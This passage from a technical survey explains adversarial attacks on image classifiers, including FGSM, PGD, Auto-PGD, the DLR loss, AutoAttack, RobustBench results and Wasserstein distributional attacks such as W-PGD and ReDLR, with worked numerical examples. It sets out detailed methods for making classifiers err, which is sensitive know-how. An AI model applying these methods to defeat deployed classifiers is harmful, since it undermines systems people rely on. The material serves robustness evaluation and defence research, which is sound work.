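In a small example, a picture has two pixels, $x=(0.5,0.5)$, and a classifier has two labels. The true label's score leads the other by $m(x)=4x_1-2x_2-0.5$, which is 0.5 here. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})\approx0.47$, and its gradient is about $(-1.51,\,0.76)$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, FGSM lowers the first pixel and raises the second, giving $x'=(0.4,0.6)$. The lead is now $-0.1$, so the classifier gets the picture wrong, and the loss rises to 0.74. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is half as large, because moving it by 0.1 as well doesn't increase the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change.

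The lead in this example is linear, so FGSM finds the worst point in the ball. Deep networks are not linear, and one long step can overshoot. Suppose that a picture can move only along one direction, and that after a displacement $t$ the lead is

$$m(t)=100\,(t-0.04)^2-0.05.$$

The correct class's lead starts at 0.11 and at first falls as $t$ grows, so FGSM increases $t$, and with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it jumps straight to $t=0.1$. The lead there is 0.31, so the classifier is more confident in the right answer than before the attack. FGSM has skipped the values of $t$ between about 0.018 and 0.062, all of which give an error.

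### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and returns to the permitted set whenever it leaves:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_xL\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the nearest permitted picture. For the $l_\infty$ norm, it clips each colour value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss. In the curved example with $\alpha=0.04$, the first step lands at $t=0.04$, where the lead is lowest and the classifier is wrong.

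Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point in the ball, and evaluators often repeat the attack from several such points. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used a step size of $\alpha=0.15\varepsilon$ for most experiments, with 20 steps for white-box attacks when measuring whole accuracy curves. Twenty steps can cover a distance of $3\varepsilon$, which is enough to cross the ball. Bai and colleagues later adapted PGD to a budget that all inputs share.

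Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running many iterations does not by itself make an attack strong. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not cut then. After each cut, it resumes from the picture with the highest loss so far. It also adds momentum, so each update keeps part of the previous update's direction.

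### What the attack should maximise

PGD can also fail because of the loss. Write $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the class scores and $p_i$ for the probabilities that softmax makes of them. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the network gives the right label a probability $p_y$ close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes. If the true label has a score of 2 and the other two labels have scores of 1 and 0, $p_y$ is about 0.67 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the prediction on any input, but the computer now rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1 and the other probabilities to 0. The gradient is then zero, so PGD stays at its current point. A defence can have this effect without anyone intending it.

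Carlini and Wagner proposed using the gap between scores directly, as $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, which is positive exactly when another label wins outright. It does not saturate in this way, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides by another gap to remove that dependence ("logits" is another word for the scores):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

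where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 it is $-0.5$, and for 2,000, 1,000 and 0 it is $-0.5$ as well. It lies between $-1$ and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive once another label is ahead.

Cross-entropy is also a flawed target for attacks when there are more than two classes, because a correctly classified picture can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. If the classifier assigns probability 0.40 to the true label and 0.30 to each of two others, it is right, with a loss of 0.92. If it assigns 0.49 to the true label and 0.51 to one other, it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would select the first picture over the second. Le and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robey and others that makes the general point.

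In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 networks trained to resist $l_\infty$ attacks, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8%, and APGD left 54.0%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss brought the average down to 48.5%. The Carlini-Wagner loss did nearly as well on average, at 49.5%, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

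### The smallest change that causes an error

The pointwise count depends only on whether PGD finds an error within $\varepsilon$, and nothing in PGD makes it stop close to the original picture. In the curved example it ends at $t=0.04$, while the nearest error is at about 0.0176. A distributional attacker who took PGD's result would use 2.3 times as much of the budget as necessary on this picture under $W_1$, and 5.1 times as much under $W_2$.

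Minimum-norm attacks have no fixed radius. They look for

$$\min_{x'}\|x'-x\|_r\quad\text{such that } f_\theta \text{ misclassifies } x'.$$

The exact minimum is the distance to misclassification $D(x,y)$, so the length of the change that such an attack finds is an estimate of $D$ from above. The best-known methods differ in how they trade length against success:

- DeepFool (2016) treats the true label's lead over each rival as linear, moves to the nearest point where one of those leads would reach zero, and repeats. In the one-dimensional example this is Newton's method, and it visits 0.0138, 0.0174 and 0.0176. It stops at the first error it reaches, which in many dimensions need not be the closest.
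- The $l_2$ attack of Carlini and Wagner (2017) minimises $\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\{m(x'),0\}$, where $m$ is again the lead. A small $c$ favours short changes and a large one favours errors, so the attacker runs the whole search for several values of $c$.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB, 2020) also works with a linear approximation of the decision boundary, but at each step it pulls the result towards the original picture.
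- The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (2021) takes gradient steps inside a ball whose radius it adjusts as it goes, shrinking the ball when the current picture is an error and enlarging it otherwise.

One can also estimate $D$ with a fixed-radius attack by binary search over the radius, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* did. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one radius also succeeds at any larger one. FGSM violates this assumption in the curved example, where it succeeds at $\varepsilon=0.05$ but fails at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

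### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers had published many defences that later attacks broke, and the usual reason was a weak test by the defence's own inventors. Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so that nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, in a single run.
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, in nine runs that each push the picture towards one particular wrong label.
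- FAB, also in nine runs towards nine labels.
- Square Attack, a random search that repeatedly changes square patches of the picture and keeps whatever lowers the true label's lead, for up to 5,000 tries.

Each gradient-based run has 100 steps. A picture counts as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails, over a total of 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random proposals. On CIFAR-10, the nine target labels are all the wrong classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they are the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest on the original picture, so the targeted runs leave out the other 990.

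Square Attack is included because it uses no gradients. It is a black-box attack, which means that it uses only the network's outputs, in this case the scores. Some black-box attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the network already gets wrong and moves in small steps along the decision boundary towards the original.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack was not enough. All figures are accuracies in per cent, at an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255 or, for the last two, the almost identical 0.031.

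| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 | 58.6 |
| Controlling neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
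| $k$-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Any of the three gradient attacks would have been enough against the network of Mądry and colleagues. APGD with cross-entropy achieved almost nothing against "controlling neural level sets", because that network's scores are so large that the gradient vanishes. When Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, which leaves the predictions unchanged, plain PGD on cross-entropy began to work. The $k$-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes, and gradients predict those changes poorly. Against it, FAB failed on every picture, and the attack without gradients did best. In all four rows, the combined figure is lower than the figure for any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

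Croce and Hein changed the procedure for defences that add randomness. They averaged 20 gradients for each step and left out FAB, because the adversarial inputs it finds are so close to the decision boundary that a little noise makes them fail. In seven of nine tests of these defences, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

### RobustBench from 2020 to 2026

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the entry test for a public leaderboard. They admit only networks that generally have useful gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. They also invite attacks designed for a particular defence, and the leaderboard shows both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

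In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was one from 2024, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and an adversarial accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. An ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% and 0%, respectively. The table compares the leaders RobustBench listed in late 2020 with the current ones. The 2020 ImageNet entry is the only $l_\infty$ network that Croce and Hein tested on that dataset, using 1,000 images, so a stronger one may have existed.

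| Test | Clean, 2020 | Adversarial, 2020 | Clean, 2026 | Adversarial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$, 0.5 | 94.74% | 80.53% | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, $l_\infty$, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The 2026 figures for CIFAR-10 under $l_2$ and for ImageNet come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of all 186 adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 under $l_\infty$, the top score has risen 7.8 points since 2020, but the 2020 leader had trained on extra photographs. The current leader used 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The rise is 16.6 points if measured from the best 2020 network trained without extra data, which scored 57.14%.

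Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024, so these scores partly reflect who has submitted. For example, the leaderboard omits the largest network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which was trained on a very large collection of web images.

That network beat the previous ImageNet record under $l_\infty$, which was just below 60%, by 11.4 points. Its score was therefore about 71%, well above the leaderboard's top entry.

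Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared each robust network with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under $l_\infty$ and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The leading robust network on ImageNet is 12.2 points less accurate than the best undefended network.

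AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports it alongside FGSM, PGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports it alongside 100-step PGD. The full test takes enough computation that some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

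Newer attacks do not always use the same limits. *Frame the adversary* (2026) compares a structure-aware attack with AutoAttack on RobustBench networks, but sets its attack's budget at a multiple of AutoAttack's, so the comparison depends on that multiple. *Auto-ART* (2026) is a testing tool that first checks for signs of misleading gradients, such as a large gap between white-box and black-box results, and then attacks under the $l_\infty$, $l_2$ and $l_1$ norms at several radii.

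### What a score bounds

A score of 73.71% is an upper bound, and how far a better attack could lower it depends on the defence. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the score of the leading network on RobustBench from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one picture in 10,000. That network relies on adversarial training alone. Scores dropped further for networks using MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. The best MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% under an attack that replaced MeanSparse's operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. On CIFAR-100, the same approach cut another MeanSparse network's score from 44.78% to 42.25%. Bunzel's ImageNet and $l_2$ leaders are also MeanSparse networks ranked by AutoAttack alone,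 so their scores may be too high as well.

One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard also has a proven lower bound on its adversarial accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and its designers proved that at least 32.24% of the pictures are safe from any attack within the limit. Its adversarial accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 points, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Each score also applies to only one norm and one radius, which a real attacker may not respect. It is a single point on the curve of pointwise accuracy against radius, and does not show how much farther than 8/255 the surviving pictures are from an error. The leader's 73.71% is also an upper bound on its accuracy under $W_1$ and $W_2$ at 8/255, and counting the unused budget lowers the $W_1$ bound to 71.4%. A tighter bound requires the pictures' distances from an error.

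## Gradient attacks with a budget shared across inputs

PGD can treat each image separately because each has its own perturbation limit. Under a Wasserstein budget with finite $p$, moving one image further leaves less of the budget for the others, so the attacker must also decide how far to move each image. Bai and colleagues extended PGD to set these distances using the gradients. They point out that earlier papers used distributional threat models to motivate training methods but tested the trained networks with pointwise attacks.

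### One round of Wasserstein PGD

The attacker starts with the $N$ pictures of the test set and repeats these steps:

1. For each picture, compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss at the picture's current position and its size $G_i$ (the sum of the absolute values of its entries for $l_\infty$, its Euclidean length for $l_2$).
2. Combine the sizes into one number for the whole set, $\Upsilon=\big(\frac1N\sum_iG_i^q\big)^{1/q}$, where $\frac1p+\frac1q=1$.
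3. Move each picture a distance of $\alpha\,(G_i/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$ in its steepest direction $h_i$, which is $\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$ for $l_\infty$ and $g_i/\|g_i\|_2$ for $l_2$.
4. Project the whole set back into the Wasserstein ball.

As a formula,

$$x_i^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_i^{(k)}+\alpha\Big(\frac{G_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{q-1}h_i\Big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ now acts on all the pictures together. The exponent $q-1$ comes from the first-order expansion for small budgets. A single round with $\alpha=\varepsilon$ is the Wasserstein version of FGSM, and many rounds with a smaller $\alpha$ are Wasserstein PGD, or W-PGD.

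Take two pictures with gradient sizes 1 and 3. The table gives the distance that each one moves in step 3.

| $p$ | $q$ | Picture with $G=1$ | Picture with $G=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 1 | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| 2 | 2 | $0.45\,\alpha$ | $1.34\,\alpha$ |
| 4/3 | 4 | $0.06\,\alpha$ | $1.67\,\alpha$ |

For each finite $p$, the $p$-th powers of the two distances average to $\alpha^p$, because $p(q-1)=q$. One round with $\alpha=\varepsilon$ therefore uses exactly the permitted budget, except for any change lost to clipping at the limits of the brightness range. As $p$ falls towards 1, nearly all of the budget goes to the picture with the steepest loss. The rule does not cover $p=1$, where $q$ is infinite.

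The projection in step 4 first uses an optimal transport solver to find the matching between the original and altered pictures with the smallest overall distance, which gives the Wasserstein distance $d$ between the two sets. The attacker then multiplies every picture's total change by $\varepsilon/d$ and clips the colour values to between 0 and 1. Because the solver takes a lot of computation, Bai and colleagues skipped it in their experiments and always matched each picture with its own altered copy. This cannot exceed the budget, because that matching is a valid transport plan. It probably leaves little of the budget unused, because different photographs are usually much further apart than an attack moves them.

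Rescaling shortens all the changes by the same factor, so it can pull a picture that has just crossed the decision boundary back to the correct side. The published pseudocode also rescales in every round, which stretches a set that is still inside the ball out to its surface.

### FGSM and PGD as the case $p=r=\infty$

If $p=\infty$, then $q=1$ and the exponent $q-1$ is zero. The factor $(G_i/\Upsilon)^{0}$ is 1 for every picture with a nonzero gradient, so the pictures no longer affect each other's steps. If $r=\infty$ as well, the steepest direction is the sign of the gradient, and step 3 becomes

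$$x_i+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i).$$

With one round and $\alpha=\varepsilon$ this is FGSM, and with many rounds it is PGD.

The match with PGD is exact only if the projection clips each picture separately. With the rescaling rule, one picture outside its limit would shorten the changes to all the others, because $d$ is the longest single move when $p=\infty$.

### Which pictures get the budget

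In a pointwise attack, a poorly chosen loss can stop the attacker from changing the classification of one picture, but that failure does not affect the others. With a shared budget, the size of the loss gradient also determines how much of the budget each picture gets, so a loss with steep gradients on the wrong pictures can ruin the attack on the whole set.

Cross-entropy is steepest on pictures that the network already gets wrong. With two labels, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the true label's lead, and its slope has size $1/(1+e^m)$. Suppose that three pictures have leads of $-3$, $0.5$ and $3$, and that the lead responds equally strongly to pixel changes in all three. Under $W_2$ the first round then looks like this:

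| Lead of the true label | Slope of the loss | Distance moved | Share of the squared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3$ (already wrong) | 0.953 | $1.61\,\alpha$ | 86% |
| $0.5$ | 0.378 | $0.64\,\alpha$ | 14% |
| $3$ | 0.047 | $0.08\,\alpha$ | 0.2% |

The attacker uses 86% of the squared budget on a picture that was already misclassified. The second picture needs the smallest perturbation to become a new error, but it receives only a seventh of that budget. If it crosses the boundary, its slope rises above one half, and the attacker perturbs it even more.

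The DLR loss has a similar flaw, because it has no upper limit on misclassified pictures. If a picture's three highest scores are 2, 1.9 and 1.8 and its true label scores 0, the loss is $2/0.2=10$, and its derivative with respect to the third-highest score is $2/0.2^2=50$. For a correctly classified picture with scores of 2, 1 and 0, no derivative is larger than 0.5. If the scores of both pictures respond similarly to pixel changes, the misclassified picture moves about 100 times as far under $W_2$ and uses about 10,000 times as much of the squared budget.

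Bai and colleagues therefore propose a rectified version, ReDLR, which is constant on errors:

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(x,y)=\min\{\mathrm{DLR}(x,y),\,0\}.$$

The rectified DLR loss equals DLR on correctly classified images. Both the loss and its gradient are zero on misclassified images, so the attack does not perturb them further.

ReDLR stops the attack from using budget on inputs that are already misclassified, but it doesn't make the attack optimal. W-PGD still moves every correctly classified input that has a nonzero gradient, whereas the greedy plan moves only the inputs it flips. Take again the four inputs at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from misclassification, with $\varepsilon=1$ under $W_2$, and suppose that all correctly classified inputs have gradients of the same size. The squared distances that the inputs move can add up to at most 4. Flipping the two nearest inputs uses 0.5. If the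 attacker divides the remaining 3.5 equally between the other two, each moves about 1.32 and neither is misclassified. Accuracy is then 50%, no lower than under a pointwise attack. Moving the third input by 1.5 instead would have lowered accuracy to 25%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Bai and colleagues ran W-PGD for 50 steps against RobustBench networks trained to resist pointwise attacks. The table gives average accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set, in per cent, with AutoAttack as the pointwise comparison.

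| Attack | Threat model | $l_\infty$, 8/255 | $l_2$, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | pointwise | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| W-PGD, cross-entropy | $W_2$ | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| W-PGD, DLR | $W_2$ | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| W-PGD, ReDLR | $W_2$ | 45.46 | 61.69 |

In the $l_\infty$ column, the attacks with cross-entropy and DLR left accuracies of 61.32% and 79.00%, both higher than under AutoAttack. The $W_2$ ball contains every permitted pointwise attack, so these figures reflect failed searches and do not measure what the networks could withstand. The networks' average accuracy without an attack is about 87%, so the DLR version reduced accuracy by less than a third as much as AutoAttack, despite having more freedom. Under $l_2$, DLR again did worse than AutoAttack, while cross-entropy did slightly better.

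Only ReDLR produced the drop in accuracy that theory predicts, to 12.2 percentage points below AutoAttack under $l_\infty$ and 14.1 under $l_2$. Because the radii are equal, these drops partly reflect the extra freedom of a $W_2$ attacker rather than a separate weakness in the networks.

The drop is present at smaller budgets too. In the paper's results for individual networks, accuracy under the $l_\infty$ norm averages about 82% pointwise and 75% under $W_2$ at 2/255, and about 75% and 65% at 4/255. On average, then, the $W_2$ attack at 2/255 did about as much damage as a pointwise attack with twice the radius. (For these smaller budgets the pointwise figures come from 50-step PGD with cross-entropy and DLR, since AutoAttack was too slow.)

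At 8/255, accuracy under $W_2$ is about 6 to 22 points lower than pointwise accuracy, depending on the network, and this variation changes the ranking. A 2023 network had the best pointwise accuracy in the comparison, 70.69%, but fell to 55.17% under $W_2$. The highest $W_2$ accuracy was 59.34%, from a 2021 network with 66.11% pointwise accuracy.

Such a reversal is possible in principle, but these numbers do not establish it, because both $W_2$ figures are upper bounds that may not be tight. For a smaller network in the same collection, W-PGD left 46.58%, whereas the newer attack of Le and colleagues left 25.2% at the same radius, so the W-PGD figure was at least 21 points too high. An error of that size could easily reverse a four-point lead.

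### CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a test with a known answer

Bai and colleagues repeated the $l_\infty$ experiment on the RobustBench networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using 5,000 ImageNet images. They plot each network separately at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and report a similar drop under $W_2$, but give no averages.

Le and colleagues later ran the same ReDLR attack on 18 networks, including newer ones. The table shows their published accuracies for five of these networks, with the $l_\infty$ norm. The pointwise column gives the lowest accuracy from the five searches they ran on every network.

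| Data and radius | Network | No attack | Pointwise | W-PGD, $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.82 | 58.72 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.86 | 28.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 65.45 | 27.90 | 14.52 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62 | 60.02 | 48.68 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-18 | 52.92 | 25.66 | 15.26 |

The $W_2$ figures are 10 to 15 points below the pointwise ones. The first network, which leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, has an adversarial accuracy of at most 58.72% under $W_2$ at 8/255.

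In an appendix experiment, Bai and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, and it succeeded on all of them. The root mean square of the changes' $l_\infty$ norms was 0.000711, less than a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. They then gave W-PGD exactly that $W_2$ budget, under which the Carlini-Wagner attack is also permitted, and W-PGD caused 934 of the pictures to be misclassified.

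W-PGD therefore missed at least 6.6% of the errors available within the budget. The tiny distances suggest that this network had little resistance to attack, and the result may not hold for robust networks at larger budgets. W-PGD took about 50 minutes and Carlini-Wagner about 4.5 hours, but they ran on different graphics processors, so the times are not directly comparable.

### Which losses rank classifiers by robust error

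The choice of loss also matters when comparing two classifiers by their worst-case loss. Le and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lower worst-case cross-entropy over a Wasserstein ball does not always have the lower robust error, which is one minus adversarial accuracy. They also prove that the mismatch can be nearly as large as possible. Both theorems hold for every $p$ from 1 to $\infty$, so they cover the pointwise model too.

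The first theorem concerns losses that depend only on the true label and the scores. Such a loss ranks every pair of classifiers as robust error does, for every finite data set and every positive radius, if and only if it has the form

$$L(f(x),y)=b_y+a\,\mathbf 1\{f\text{ misclassifies }x\},\qquad a>0.$$

The constants $b_y$ may differ between labels, but $a$ must be the same for all of them. So the loss must be a count of errors, up to a scale factor and a fixed offset for each label. The same condition is necessary and sufficient when there is no attacker.

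These losses work because permitted attacks cannot change labels. The average of the $b_y$ is therefore the same for every classifier and attack, and what remains is $a$ times the robust error. A two-class example from the paper shows how the usual losses violate the condition. Let every input have label 1, and let a classifier give every input the scores $(t,0)$ with $t>0$. This classifier is always right, and no attack can change its output, but its cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is 0.644 for $t=0.1$, 0.313 for $t=1$ and 0.007 for $t=5$.

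The proof in the other direction uses such differences to construct a wrong ranking. Suppose one classifier gives 90% of the data the scores $(5,0)$ and gets the other 10% wrong with $(-1,0)$. Its error is 10% and its average cross-entropy is about 0.14. A second classifier gives every input the scores $(0.1,0)$. It makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.644, so ranking by cross-entropy puts the classifier with errors first.

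To extend this to a positive radius, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and keep the scores constant in a region around each one. Under $W_\infty$, an attacker cannot move any probability out of these regions. For finite $p$, the attacker can move some, but too little to change the ranking. A version of the proof also works for bounded input spaces, such as those of images.

### A lower loss with a robust error near one

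The second theorem applies to losses that meet two conditions for some label. Some correct scores must have a lower loss than all wrong scores, and the loss on correct scores must reach or approach a value at least as high as the lowest possible loss on wrong scores. Cross-entropy meets both conditions because, with $K$ classes, its values on correct scores run from near 0 to near $\log K$, while its value on wrong scores can be as low as $\log 2$. DLR, the hinge loss and the plain difference between scores also qualify. So does ReDLR, which is 0 on all wrong scores and approaches 0 on some correct ones.

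For every such loss and every positive radius, there are a data set and two classifiers such that the first classifier has a robust error of 0 and the second has a robust error as close to 1 as desired, but the second has the lower worst-case loss.

The construction is short enough to work through for two classes and $W_1$. All the data are copies of a single input with label 1. Classifier $F$ gives the scores $(10,0)$ everywhere except at one point, at a distance of $\varepsilon/0.99$ from the data, where it gives $(0,0)$. Ties count as errors. Moving a share of 0.99 of the probability to that point costs exactly $\varepsilon$, so the robust error of $F$ is 99%. Its worst-case cross-entropy is

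$$0.01\log(1+e^{-10})+0.99\log 2\approx0.6862.$$

Classifier $H$ gives the scores $(0.01,0)$ to every input. No attack can make it err, but its loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.01})\approx0.6882$. $F$ has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than $H$.

With ten classes, the difference can be larger. If $H$ scores the true label 0.01 above nine tied labels, its loss is about 2.29. $F$ can keep its loss at 0.69 if, at the bad point, it ties the true label with only one other label and gives the rest very low scores. In the proof for $W_\infty$, 99% of the data is at 0 and 1% is at $3\varepsilon$. The bad point is at $\varepsilon$, which only the data at 0 can reach.

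### The same reversal on trained networks

Le and colleagues illustrated the theorems with trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared one ResNet-18 with eight other networks, first on the ordinary test set. For each network, they collected points to which each image could be moved, then separately found the allocation of the budget that caused the most errors and the one that produced the highest cross-entropy. One of the eight had both higher adversarial accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 for $p=1$, 2 and $\infty$.

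This does not establish a reversal of the true worst cases, because the search for destinations was for nearby errors rather than points with the highest loss. The true worst-case cross-entropy could be considerably higher for either network.

For the second theorem, they reduced the data set to a single unaltered CIFAR-10 picture, chosen separately for each of the eight pairs. One network misclassified the picture, while the other correctly classified it and all the destinations considered. In each case the loss was highest at the original picture, so the attacker's best choice was to leave it alone. The first network therefore had an error rate of 100% and the second 0%, even though the first had the lower cross-entropy. These examples show that cross-entropy can rank two networks wrongly on a picture even without an attack. Because each example is a single hand-picked picture, they don't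 show how often this would alter a comparison over a whole test set.

The theorems do not show how often a loss ranks trained networks incorrectly, either. They cover all measurable classifiers, which in practice means any rule for assigning scores, including one with an error at a single isolated point. A ReLU network could imitate $F$ with a score that dips steeply around that point, but the proofs give no reason to think that training produces such networks. The first theorem also requires a loss to rank *every* pair correctly, so one contrived pair is enough to rule out a loss that might still rank nearly all trained networks correctly.

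The theorems also do not show that minimising worst-case cross-entropy leads to a fragile classifier. In the example, $H$ has a higher loss than $F$ only because its scores are so close together. Multiplying them by 1,000 changes none of its predictions and lowers its loss to about 0.00005, far below that of $F$. A learner who could choose any classifier would prefer this version of $H$, which has no robust error, to $F$. Research on consistency covers the separate question of whether a classifier that nearly minimises a surrogate loss also nearly minimises the error.

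An attacker cannot replace cross-entropy or ReDLR with an error count in W-PGD, because the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the attacker needs a gradient only to find errors. Once the search has returned candidate perturbed images and their distances from the originals, the attacker can use the error count to decide which images get the budget.

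## Attacks that search for nearby errors and then allocate the budget

Wasserstein PGD uses the gradient of a loss both to search for errors and to set how far each image moves. The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) of Le and colleagues does these in separate stages. It first collects altered images that the network misclassifies, along with their distances from the originals. It then allocates the budget among them to maximize the number of errors. If the search returned the exact distance to misclassification for every input, the second stage would solve the knapsack problem exactly, so any shortfall comes from the search.

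### Finding an error and bisecting back to the boundary

The search takes up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$ from each picture, so it never gets further than $4\varepsilon$ from the original. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the true label's score and another label's score.

The runner-up is not always the best label to target. Suppose the true label's score leads label B's by 1 and label C's by 2. If the gap to B closes at a rate of 5 per unit of distance and the gap to C at a rate of 20, B would catch up at a distance of 0.2 and C at 0.1. In an earlier version of the paper, Le and colleagues try a step towards every rival label during the first ten rounds and keep the step that brings a rival closest to overtaking the true label. After that they target a single rival to keep the search from switching between labels.

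The walk stops once the network misclassifies the picture, usually a little beyond the decision boundary. Bisection then removes the excess by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the segment between the original picture and the misclassified one. If the network gets the midpoint wrong, the midpoint replaces the misclassified end of the segment. Otherwise, it replaces the correctly classified end. Twelve halvings shrink a segment of length $4\varepsilon$ to about $0.001\varepsilon$.

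This saving matters when pictures share a budget. If the walk ends at $1.25\varepsilon$ and the boundary is at $1.05\varepsilon$, leaving the picture where the walk ended uses 42% more budget under $W_2$ than moving it back to the boundary. For $p=\infty$, only whether the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ matters. Le and colleagues compared four other attacks with and without bisection. For $p=\infty$, bisection lowered the average accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points for Wasserstein PGD and by at most 0.03 points for the rest. Wasserstein PGD moves some pictures further than $\varepsilon$, and bisection can bring them back within the limit.

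Bisection finds a boundary crossing on one straight line, and a closer error may lie in a different direction.

### Allocating the probability with a linear program

Let $x_{i1},x_{i2},\dots$ be the candidates for picture $x_i$, and add the unaltered picture as $x_{i0}$. Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance from $x_i$ to $x_{ij}$, and let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if the network gets $x_{ij}$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses how much probability $w_{ij}$ to send from $x_i$ to $x_{ij}$ by solving

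$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}w_{ij}e_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jw_{ij}=\frac1N\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}d_{ij}^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

The first constraint requires the attacker to assign all the probability at each picture, though it may stay where it is. The second is the Wasserstein budget. For $p=\infty$, the attacker instead discards every candidate further away than $\varepsilon$ and picks an error from the rest, if there is one. Replacing $e_{ij}$ with cross-entropy gives the attack that raises that loss the most over the same candidates.

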